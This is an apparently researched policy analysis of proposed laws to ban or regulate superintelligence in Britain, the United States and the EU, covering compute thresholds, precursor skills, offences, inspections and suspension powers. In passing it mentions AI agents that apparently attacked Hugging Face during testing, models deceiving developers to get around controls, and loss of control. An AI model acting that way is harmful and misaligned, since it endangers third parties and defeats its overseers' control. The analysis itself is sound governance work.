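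Training compute is also a poor measure of danger. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations, and none was superintelligent. Conversely, a developer can often get better answers from a finished model without increasing its training compute, by running it longer on each problem.

Compute thresholds become outdated because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it falls tenfold in about 2.1 years (log 10 ÷ log 3). At that rate, someone who needed 10^26 operations to build a dangerous system when a law passed would need only 10^25 about two years later.

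Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Their 95% confidence interval ran from five to fourteen months, and where the true figure falls in that range greatly affects how long a compute threshold in a statute stays useful.

| Time for required compute to halve | Fall in one year | Time for a tenfold fall |
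|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 1.4 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 2.2 years |
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.9 years |

The actual uncertainty is wider than the interval. The estimate measures how well models predict text, so it leaves out later advances in teaching them to reason and use tools. Hans Gundlach and colleagues argued in 2025 that most of the measured gain came from changes that help large models much more than small ones. If they are right, no single rate describes how quickly a threshold becomes outdated.

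It is unclear whether the new American department should raise or lower the House bill's threshold each year, because a single number cannot both keep a fixed capability out of reach and cover only the largest developers. To keep a fixed capability out of reach while the compute it needs falls threefold a year, the department would have to cut the threshold from 10^25 to about 3.7 × 10^23 after three years. That is only slightly more than OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020, and many companies that have nothing to do with frontier AI could exceed it. To cover only the largest developers, it would have to raise the threshold, because those developers have been increasing their training compute by about four to five times a year.

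### Precursor skills and automated AI research

One advantage of precursors is that officials can look for them in models that already exist. The British draft makes compute a precursor resource and requires the Home Secretary to specify four precursor skills by regulation.

| Skill | What the system can do independently | An ordinary product that might come close |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity attack | Gain unauthorised access to computer systems | A tool for testing a company's own defences |
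| Human manipulation | Persuade or deceive people into acts that foreseeably cause serious harm | A chatbot that writes very persuasive messages |
| Financial resource acquisition | Obtain or direct enough money to buy infrastructure, services or staff | An automated trading system |
| High-risk technology development | Design, make or obtain weapons, or vehicles and robots that endanger the public | Software that designs drones |

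The definition excludes ordinary products largely through the word "independently." A system has a skill independently if the people involved have only a nominal role, merely carry out its directions, or otherwise lack meaningful control over the important steps. Software that does the calculations for a drone designer who makes the main decisions would not have a precursor skill. The manipulation clause also has an exception for cases in which the system persuades people only to express opinions or do other things that the European Convention on Human Rights protects as free expression.

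The draft would require developers to take precautions against a "material" improvement in any of these skills, meaning one that a qualified expert would regard as a "meaningful increase", but it does not ban a model simply for having one. This would be difficult to apply to general-purpose models, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking too. To address this, the regulations would have to make developers identify and manage related abilities that could transfer to a precursor skill. That rule could stop most progress in general-purpose AI or almost none, depending on how strictly the Home Secretary applied it.

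The American bill has a similar list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call, these include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Deception is the broadest. A program that bluffs at poker deceives its opponents, and a chatbot that can play a liar in a story could probably deceive its user. Unless the bill limits deception to harmful cases, as the British draft limits manipulation, almost every current chatbot might have this characteristic.

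Both bills single out AI that does AI research, because such systems could speed up every later step. Casar told reporters that the American bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The British draft calls automated AI research and development a "precursor accelerant" and makes intentionally pursuing it an offence. The draft covers AI systems that do a substantial part of the work of choosing research questions, designing and training models, producing training data or designing specialised chips.

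The British offence applies only if the AI acts with "material autonomy". This means that the system determines or materially influences the aims or methods of the research, and that no person has specified or approved them before each important stage. A company could therefore let AI plan and run its experiments as long as an employee approved every stage in advance. The research might be lawful even if that employee approved hundreds of plans a day without reading them. The definition of an independent skill disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but the definition of material autonomy has no such wording. Adding it would close this gap.

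A definition based on precursors can also fail to cover a dangerous system. The four British skills are based on the theory that a system would gain power by hacking, manipulating people, raising money and building weapons. A system might instead become dangerous through an ability that nobody thought to list, such as very good long-term planning. The draft lets the Home Secretary add skills, but somebody would have to recognise the danger first.

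### Why criminal law demands certainty

Courts expect criminal laws to be clearer than ordinary regulations because a person who misreads a criminal ban can go to prison, while a company that misreads a regulation may have to pay a fine.

In the United States this rule comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process. Under the vagueness doctrine, courts refuse to enforce a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, or that is loose enough for officials to enforce arbitrarily. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes posing "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and estimate its risk, with no clear idea of how much risk was enough.

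A trial over an unfinished superintelligence could raise the same problem. The judge and jury would have to imagine the completed system and decide whether it could disempower humanity. But the Court in *Johnson* also said that laws are usually valid when they apply a standard of risk to what a defendant actually did. A prosecution that relied on test results from an existing model would have a stronger legal basis than one that relied on predictions about its successor.

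The vagueness doctrine might also protect developers less than ordinary people. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court accepted less precision in laws that regulate businesses, because businesses can study the rules and ask officials to explain them. It added that a law is less likely to be unfairly vague if it punishes only people who knew what they were doing. A company that said it intended to build superintelligence would have difficulty arguing that it did not understand the term.

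In Britain the comparable rule is Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment for an act that was not a crime when the person committed it. The European Court of Human Rights has held that a law must also define crimes clearly enough for people to foresee what would make them liable, if necessary with a lawyer's help. The court does not demand perfect precision. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicinal products, including vitamin C, complained that the law defined such products too vaguely. He lost, partly because the court expected professionals to take special care in assessing the risks of their work.

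An American court can refuse to enforce a vague law. British judges would try to interpret a vague Act of Parliament narrowly enough to satisfy Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If they could not, they could declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but it would stay in force until Parliament changed it.

### Letting officials update the definition

A legislature can make a definition more precise and keep it current by letting officials set and revise the details. In the British draft, the regulations on precautions may set tests and thresholds that count as evidence of a material improvement in a precursor skill. Before making the regulations, the Home Secretary would have to give Parliament an assessment of the threats and the evidence, and would then have to review that assessment at least every six months.

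Those tests would be evidence, but not conclusive. A developer whose model passed every official test might still have to defend it in court against an expert who thought the improvement was meaningful. The drafters probably wanted to prevent companies from training models to pass the tests while becoming more dangerous in other ways. But developers could then never be sure they were within the law.

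Parliament would have less control over some updates than others. New precursor skills would need a vote in both Houses, but new precursor resources would take effect unless one House objected. The rule for new accelerants is unclear because of a drafting slip. The power to add accelerants is in subsection (4), but the clause requires a vote on regulations made under "subsection (5)", the subsection that contains the requirement itself. Read literally, the draft would let a minister extend a serious crime to a new field of research without a vote. MPs could easily correct this in committee.

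American courts have accepted arrangements of this kind. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the attorney general temporarily ban a new drug to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety", even though the ban made it a crime to make or sell the drug. Congress had limited when he could do this, and a superintelligence law would need similar limits. It would also need to grant the power explicitly. After *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so the new department could not settle the meaning of "most domains" just by publishing an interpretation.

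Frequent updates create a problem for developers, because training a large model can take months. If the Home Secretary added a skill during training, Article 7 would protect the work already done, but continuing might be a crime. A transition period would give the developer time to adjust, but it would also give a dangerous project time to finish. The Home Secretary could not use regulations to change the definition of superintelligence in clause 3, so Parliament would have to pass another Act if the definition proved too broad or too narrow.

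## How would a ban or a pause work, and how would it be enforced?

The British draft would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, or to take an unreasonable risk of building it by accident. The American bill combines a permanent ban on superintelligence with a temporary pause on the largest new models. Under either bill, officials would have to act before anyone finished a superintelligent system, because it could overpower them. Most of the enforcement powers therefore apply to today's AI companies and their suppliers.

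ControlAI published the British draft before Sobel introduced his bill, so the version before Parliament may differ from it in places.

### The British offences

Clause 7 of the draft covers intentional and reckless conduct. A developer commits the intentional offence by doing work designed to develop a superintelligent system or to make one easier to develop. Work designed to achieve a material improvement in a precursor skill, such as hacking, automatically counts as such work. A security company that trained a model to break into networks without human direction could therefore be guilty even if it had no interest in superintelligence. It could not defend itself by showing that it meant to benefit people, followed an industry code of practice, or did the work as a sideline to other research.

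The draft's offences bind the Crown, which includes government departments and the armed forces. GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, therefore could not lawfully train an AI system to hack independently. The offences might also cover some of AISI's work, because safety testers sometimes give a model extra training to find out how dangerous it could become.

The reckless offence covers developers who do not intend to produce superintelligence or help someone else produce it. A prosecutor would have to show that the work carried a substantial risk of either outcome. The prosecutor would also have to show that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead regardless, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have.

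Two rules would make the prosecutor's job easier. If the work led to a material improvement in a precursor skill, the court would presume a substantial risk. And if the developer broke the Home Secretary's regulations on precautions in a way connected with that risk, the breach would be enough to prove recklessness unless there was evidence to the contrary. Obeying the regulations would not, by itself, be enough to disprove recklessness.

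The court would also have to consider any extra precautions the developer took to prevent superintelligence, but it would give no credit for precautions meant to manage a superintelligence once it existed, such as keeping it on an isolated network.

The draft's test is stricter than the one English courts normally apply. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords quashed the convictions of two boys, aged 11 and 12, who had set fire to newspapers and burned down part of a shop. Neither boy had realised the fire might spread, and the judges held that a person who is unaware of a risk is not reckless about it. Under the draft, a developer who never thought about the risk could still be guilty. Otherwise, companies could avoid liability by not investigating what their models might become.

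### Whether recklessness would deter ordinary research

The presumption of risk could apply to very weak systems, because the draft measures improvement against a system's own earlier ability. Suppose a student trains a small programming model, and its hacking ability improves from very poor to poor. An expert could honestly call that a meaningful increase, and a court would then have to presume a substantial risk of superintelligence. The student could reply that a reasonable person would have gone ahead, since much better hacking models already existed. That argument should succeed, but the student might first face a police investigation for a crime that carries a life sentence.

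A student who had deliberately trained the model to hack could not use the argument, because the intentional offence has no reasonableness test. Parliament could remove most such cases by comparing each system with the best already available. The disadvantage is that weaker developers could then lawfully catch up with the leaders.

Public prosecutors would probably not charge students, because they bring cases only when a prosecution is in the public interest. But in England and Wales anyone can start a private prosecution unless the law requires an official's consent. The draft has no such requirement, unlike the Bribery Act 2010, so a campaign group could prosecute an AI laboratory. The Director of Public Prosecutions could take over the case and stop it, but by then the case might already have driven away the laboratory's investors.

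American researchers may have less to fear. According to Tom's Guide, the prison terms in the American bill are for "certain company decisionmakers and unaffiliated individuals" who break the law recklessly, which suggests junior employees would not face them. American courts also usually define recklessness as consciously ignoring a serious risk, so unless the bill sets its own test, a researcher who had not noticed the risk would not be guilty.

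### Penalties and forfeiture in the British draft

An individual could go to prison for life for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, or for pursuing automated AI research. A court could fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover for the previous year, whichever was greater. The Online Safety Act 2023 uses the same formula. A company with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion, plus about £2.7 million for each day that the offence continued.

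A company that expected superintelligence to earn it hundreds of billions might accept a fine of that size. Forfeiture is a greater threat because the company would lose the product. After a conviction for one of these offences, the court would have to confiscate the models, datasets, code and research records involved, and all copies of them, and have them destroyed unless investigators needed them.

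The same rule covers hardware. If the offence involved 16,000 chips worth £20,000 each, the court would have to destroy £320 million of equipment that universities and hospitals could have used. The draft has no exception for an innocent owner, such as a cloud company that rented out its chips in good faith. Parliament would probably have to add one, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects property.

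Individuals could also be liable for offences by their employer or by a company they helped. Anyone partly responsible for another person's offence, or who took part in the activities behind it, would count as having committed it too, and that could include an investor or a data centre engineer. To avoid conviction, they would have to show that they did not intend to contribute to an offence, could not reasonably have known that they might be doing so, and took all reasonable steps to prevent it.

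### How British officials would find and stop a project

Sobel wants ministers to treat superintelligence as a national security threat, so the draft puts the Home Secretary, the minister for policing and domestic security, in charge of enforcement. The Home Secretary could delegate the work to a public authority, and AISI would be an obvious candidate.

Officials would look for large projects mainly through the companies that supply computing power. The Home Secretary would designate the main suppliers, and each would keep a register of its customers, how much computing power each one received and, if known, its purpose. They would also regularly report to the government their total capacity and the share that went to their largest customers. Any supplier, designated or not, would have to report a customer it suspected of using its chips to commit an offence, much as banks must report suspected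 money laundering.

Inspectors could then carry out a challenge inspection, a term borrowed from the Chemical Weapons Convention. They could enter business premises without a warrant, copy records, demand explanations and test any AI system they found there. They could also stop the company from watching the tests or keeping the detailed results, which would make it harder to train the next model to pass. Designated suppliers, and developers covered by the rules on precautions, could face an inspection even if nobody suspected them of an offence.

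If inspectors found a problem, the Home Secretary could issue a suspension notice or an emergency direction.

| | Suspension notice | Emergency direction |
|---|---|---|
| When the Home Secretary can use it | A breach of the law has happened or is likely, and continuing the work could contribute to superintelligence | A precursor skill is at or near a level that threatens national security, even if nobody has broken the law |
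| What it can order | Stop an activity or stop using certain systems | The same, plus any other necessary and proportionate step |
| Longest period | No limit in the draft | Six months, renewable |
| Role of Parliament | None | Receives a statement of reasons before each renewal |

The six-month limit is a weak safeguard, because a minister who believed a breach was likely could issue a suspension notice lasting several years and never explain it to Parliament. The draft gives companies no right of appeal and no compensation. They could seek judicial review, but judges would mainly examine whether the minister had acted lawfully, not whether the model was dangerous. Meanwhile, 16,000 idle chips would cost about £770,000 a day at a rental price of £2 per chip per hour.

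Anyone who disobeyed a notice or direction could go to prison for up to two years. A developer who kept training after such a warning would also find it harder to fight a charge of recklessness.

The draft would also require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme, so that a developer who had taken the required measures could report an accidental result without fearing prosecution. Employees would get a secure, anonymous channel to the police or another law enforcement authority, and retaliating against them would be a crime. Some would probably use the channel, since the Los Angeles Times reports that staff at several AI companies endorsed the American bill. One of them, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, called an "existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of current development.

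Two drafting problems would weaken these protections. The draft gives whistle-blowers immunity "under this Part", which means Part 4, on enforcement, but the offences of building superintelligence are in Part 2. Read literally, it would protect an engineer charged with obstructing an inspector, but not one charged with helping to build the system. The Act would also come into force three months after royal assent, while the Home Secretary would have six months to set up the two schemes, so for up to three months a developer could face a life sentence with no safe way to report a mistake.

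### The American ban and pause

The American ban would prohibit developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide. A company that bought a finished system from abroad would therefore break the law, as would a company that built one.

The pause on models above the compute threshold would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its safety rules in place. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call. They would also need the department's authorisation to develop or distribute such a model. The bill would separately ban systems with precursor characteristics. Casar said in the sponsors' release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate, that the bill would "immediately halt" such dangerous capabilities.

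The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. It could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. This might be possible if inspectors found the system before anyone ran it, but a system able to disempower humanity might prevent officials from reaching it. In case these measures fail, the British draft requires plans for the armed forces, the police and the intelligence services to respond to a superintelligence, and a rehearsal every six months.

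Individuals who broke the American law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The sponsors compare this with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which are harsher. Since 2004, anyone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without authority has faced at least 25 years in prison.

Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk (2026) explains as legal action that would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. This is a credible threat to a small company that only trains models, but a judge would be very reluctant to dissolve a company whose search engine or cloud business has millions of users. Most American companies also hold their charters from a state, often Delaware, and would argue that federal officials cannot cancel them. The company could also have to forfeit its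 intellectual property and other assets linked to the offence, because an ordinary dissolution might end with the sale of a dangerous model to the highest bidder.

### One training run under both bills

Imagine a company that wants to train a general-purpose model on 16,000 rented chips for 90 days. Each chip does about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and 90 days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training compute would be:

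16,000 × (4 × 10^14) × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 5 × 10^25 operations

That is five times the threshold reported for the American House bill. The British draft has no compute threshold for its offences.

| Stage | If the company is in Britain | If the company is in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The company screens its training data and makes sure that training does not reward precursor skills. It needs no approval. | During the pause, it may not start. Afterwards, it submits a plan and waits for authorisation. |
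| Renting chips | The supplier records the customer, the quantity and any known purpose, and reports suspicions. | The sponsors' summary mentions no duty on suppliers. |
| Training | Inspectors may visit and test the unfinished model. | The department monitors the model for dangerous abilities. |
| A jump in hacking ability | The company decides whether to stop and report it. The Home Secretary may order a halt. | The department supervises removal of the ability or orders the company to disable the model. |
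| Release | The company needs no approval, but commits a crime if it intentionally deploys a superintelligence. | The department approves or refuses deployment. |

The jump in hacking ability is the hardest stage for the British company. Suppose on day 60 its model breaks into 30% of the practice networks in a test, up from 10% for its predecessor. An expert would probably call that a meaningful increase, and the company still has 30 days of expensive training left. If it stops and reports the result, the self-reporting scheme should protect it, provided it took the required precautions. If it carries on, a prosecutor can cite the test as a warning the company ignored.

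The American company would have known earlier whether officials considered its plan acceptable. But even if they approved the plan, the resulting model could still be illegal, because the ban on precursor characteristics would still apply. The department might order the company to remove the hacking ability, which is difficult to do reliably. Researchers have often restored abilities that developers had trained a model not to show, sometimes with very little extra training.

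### Whether inspectors could act in time

British officials could easily miss the imagined run if they relied on suppliers' reports. If reports were due every three months, the company could start training just after one and finish around the time of the next. It could also divide the work among four suppliers so that it was not a large customer of any of them, although training across several sites is slower and more complicated. Requiring monthly reports and comparing suppliers' customer registers would both help.

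A register of customers does not clearly show whether they are training models or running them for the public, because companies use the same chips for both. Suppliers rely mainly on what customers tell them, although an alert supplier could notice a large training run, which keeps thousands of chips busy and exchanging data for weeks. Companies that own their chips are a bigger gap, because they have no outside supplier to report them and the draft does not clearly require them to record their own use.

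Small projects would be almost impossible to find this way. Someone who downloads a capable model and trains it further to hack might need only a few dozen chips. The offence would be the same as for a large company, but officials would probably hear of it only from an insider.

Frontier projects are harder to keep secret than smaller ones because they need hundreds of skilled staff and billions in investment. Few investors would put that much money into a project if they could go to prison for it. A ban that deterred only the largest companies would still stop the projects most likely to produce superintelligence soon, but it would become less effective as the compute needed to build superintelligence fell.

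Officials who know about a project still have to recognise the danger. OpenAI took about a week to connect the Hugging Face attack with its own test, and inspectors on a short visit would know a model less well than its developers. A rule requiring approval before public deployment would also have applied too late to prevent that attack. The American requirement for approval before development would apply early enough, but officials would have to predict a model's abilities from a plan.

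American inspectors might also need a warrant if a company refused to let them in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court imposed that requirement on workplace safety inspectors. The Court has allowed inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing. To use this exception, Congress would have to persuade the courts that AI development is one of those industries.

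### A moratorium on data centres

A building site is much harder to hide than a training run. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres. He announced it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as a "reasonable pause to the development of AI", according to his office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

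A site would count as an AI data centre if it developed or ran AI models "at scale", a phrase that the bill does not define. It would also count if it had a power capacity above 20 megawatts and either liquid cooling or equipment that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers. The company could not build a new site for the 16,000 chips in the imagined run, which might need 1.4 kilowatts each with cooling and other overheads, or about 22 megawatts in total.

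Because the moratorium does not restrict training, developers could still rent chips at existing sites and keep making more capable models in the data centres they already had. Better training methods would also let them do more with the same chips. Much would depend on the meaning of "upgrading", which the bill does not define. If a company could replace old chips with newer ones, it could greatly increase a site's computing power without building anything.

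The power and cooling test does not mention AI, so it would also cover a large cryptocurrency mine or a liquid-cooled supercomputer for weather forecasting. This partly supports the objection by the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The claim is probably exaggerated for the near term, since existing data centres would keep running, but demand for ordinary online services would continue to grow.

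The Energy Secretary would enforce the bill, and could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The bill contains no fines or prison terms. If a company kept building, the government would probably have to ask a court to stop it. Refusing permits might achieve little, because local authorities issue many of the permits a data centre needs.

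### Who decides that a pause may end

The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would end when the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had done its work, which could take years. The Department of Homeland Security opened two months after President George W. Bush signed the law creating it in November 2002, but it combined 22 existing agencies. The AI department would have to hire many of its experts from the companies it would regulate. Federal agencies also usually need a year or more to propose a major rule, consider public comments and publish the final version.

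A pause of this kind would give companies a reason to want regulation quickly. Delay suits them now because they can keep developing models while Congress and the agencies argue. Under the pause, they could not train their largest models until the rules were in place. But they would also press for weak rules, and a president who shared their view could appoint a secretary to write such rules. If the president instead wanted the pause to continue, he or she could delay the rules by leaving the department short of staff. The bill's expert board would only advise the secretary, so it could not block weak rules or end a needless delay.

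Under S. 4214, the moratorium would last until Congress had passed laws to ensure federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement and share the industry's wealth. New data centres would also have to avoid raising consumers' electricity bills or worsening climate change, do without government subsidies, create union jobs and have the consent of local communities. One of the laws would have to end the moratorium expressly, so S. 4214 would in practice ban data centre construction unless Congress passed a new law to lift the ban.

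A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, though 41 senators could block a repeal with a filibuster. Several of the conditions have little to do with whether AI is safe, so the moratorium could continue after researchers solved the safety problems, or end before they did.

Critics mainly object that a long prohibition would deprive people of the benefits of more capable AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" in an ITIF statement (2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. This objection is stronger against the permanent ban than against the pause, which would only delay these benefits.

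The sponsors reply that the companies have already accepted that they might have to stop. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites statements in which Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic said they would halt or pause work if they could not make their models safe, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to back up those statements. Casar told reporters that letting companies set their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

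That reply justifies a pause more easily than a permanent ban, because the companies promised to stop only until they had adequate safeguards. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, neither the Home Secretary nor the American department could authorise anyone to build it until Parliament or Congress changed the law.

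## What can a legislature require short of a ban?

A legislature that does not ban superintelligence can still require developers to publish safety plans, report incidents, allow audits, submit models for testing, or pay for the harm they cause. California and the European Union already have laws of this kind in force. But almost none of the existing or proposed laws would stop a developer from training a model that its own staff believed might be superintelligent.

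Two months before training ends, a developer's safety team might warn management that the company's next model may be superintelligent. The model would still be unreleased and would have harmed nobody. The applicable law would determine who outside the company learns of the warning, who can stop the work, and what evidence they need.

### A voluntary accord

The state has the least power under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. No court can enforce it, although Trump calls it "morally binding".

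An auditor working under the accord might hear of the safety team's warning, but only the company could act on it. Fear of angering a president who controls federal contracts and chip exports might deter the company from ignoring its auditor, but only if the president wanted the work to stop.

### Published safety plans and incident reports

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how they measure catastrophic risks, what they do when a model reaches a dangerous level, and how they protect the model from theft. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

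SB 53 enforces a company's own promises, so it is only as strict as those promises. If the imagined developer's framework said the company would stop training a model that might escape human control, carrying on would be illegal, but if it said only that managers would review the risk, the company could carry on after the review. The company may also rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

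Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. It might have qualified under a separate provision for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. A prediction that a model may be superintelligent is not an incident, so the office would more probably learn of it from the summaries of risks from internal use that large developers normally send every three months. If the prediction came with two months of training left, the summary could arrive after the model was finished.

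New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but requires developers to report incidents sooner, within 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this rule, so New York will have no greater power than California to keep a dangerous model off the market.

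### Compulsory audits

Illinois's SB 315 added mandatory independent audits to the state model. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the bill passed shortly before federal lawmakers released their own draft in June 2026. By July, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) listed it among state statutes. Safety frameworks are weaker without audits because developers judge their own compliance.

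The federal draft, by Obernolte and Trahan, was the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It ran to 269 pages, most of them on other subjects such as jobs, education and cyber security. Trahan's office said in its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) that the draft would raise the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistle-blowers to national standards. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the main terms:

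- Developers with revenue above $500 million would publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical incidents within 15 days.
- Auditors licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body that has since changed its name, would check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework was good enough.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.
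- Employees who suffered retaliation for reporting a violation could get their jobs back, with double back pay.
- The three-year preemption would cover state laws aimed specifically at the development of AI models.

The draft would also have authorised $100 million a year for the Center, about ten times its present budget, although Congress would have had to approve the money separately. It gave no one the power to suspend a model. The attorney general could have asked a court to make a developer obey the Act, but the Act did not forbid dangerous models.

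The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and Roll Call reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July the sponsors turned the draft's section on frontier models into the FRONTIER Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, with no action since.

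The FRONTIER Act is stricter than the June draft. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical incident. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post about the bill, points out that three of the four kinds of incident require no harm. Loss of control, for example, would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so the Act would have required it to report by 23 July. Under the June draft, it could have waited until 4 August.

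The bill also requires two separate checks. An auditor would visit every large developer once a year to see whether it had kept to its framework. Very large developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework was adequate. The verifier would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would report to the Commerce Department at least every six months. If it concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

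The verifier's standard is permissive. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, weighing the probability and size of each. Suppose the verifier expects a 90% chance that a superintelligence will produce $20 trillion in benefits and a 10% chance that it will cause $100 trillion in damage. The expected benefit is $18 trillion and the expected damage is $10 trillion, so the model passes despite the 10% chance of disaster. The regulations could add an upper limit on risk, but the bill does not require one.

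Verification would also start slowly. Officials would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers could wait up to a year after the first suitable verifier got its licence, so the first assessment might come more than eighteen months after the Act passed. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements are ready, according to Capitol Releases.

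A start-up that was funded by investors and sold nothing could also escape the stricter duties, because a "large" developer must have more than $50 million in revenue over three years as well as $1 billion in AI spending. That is an odd gap in a law about catastrophic risk, since a company aiming straight for superintelligence might have nothing to sell until it succeeded.

### Powers to restrict or suspend a model

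The EU's AI Act gives officials more control over the market than any of the American state laws. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", and the Commission can also put smaller models in this category. Developers of models in this category must test them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

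Those duties have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the developer to reduce the risk, restrict sales, or withdraw the model from the European market. The fine for refusing is up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

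The companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires signatories to assess the risk of loss of control, so the safety team's warning should appear in the report they send to the Commission about a new model. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that the system also depends on whether institutions have the capacity to run it. An office that takes three months to evaluate a model can do little about a problem that the developer noticed two months before training ended.

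However, the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If the imagined company were American and used its model only internally, the Commission would have no model to withdraw from the market. Yet a model that did AI research inside the company could be more dangerous than one that answered customers' questions, because it could help build its successor.

The FRONTIER Act would cover internal models. Its section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last 45 days and would require only a preliminary determination. A final order could last 90 days and would require a written finding of fact, with a new finding for each renewal. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime. The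 company could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order.

A warning that a model "may be" superintelligent would probably be enough for the Secretary to issue a provisional order. A final order would be harder to justify, because the Secretary would need to show that an unfinished model posed a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The company's lawyers would argue that the safety team's warning was only a guess. The best evidence would come from tests of the partly trained model, and 45 days might be enough to run them.

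Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, replacing the improvised method the administration used to make Anthropic suspend access to a model. Trahan calls the present system "ad hoc, opaque and blunt" (Whitford, 2026, *Trahan makes post-recess push for frontier AI bill in US House*). The clause would protect companies from arbitrary orders, but it would also limit what officials could do about a danger that did not fit the definition.

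The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran have proposed a more direct power in the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants the bill passed before this Congress ends, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). But it covers only systems that companies offer to others and that earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The imagined model has earned nothing, so the department could not order its shutdown. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, and the Hugging Face attack began during such testing.

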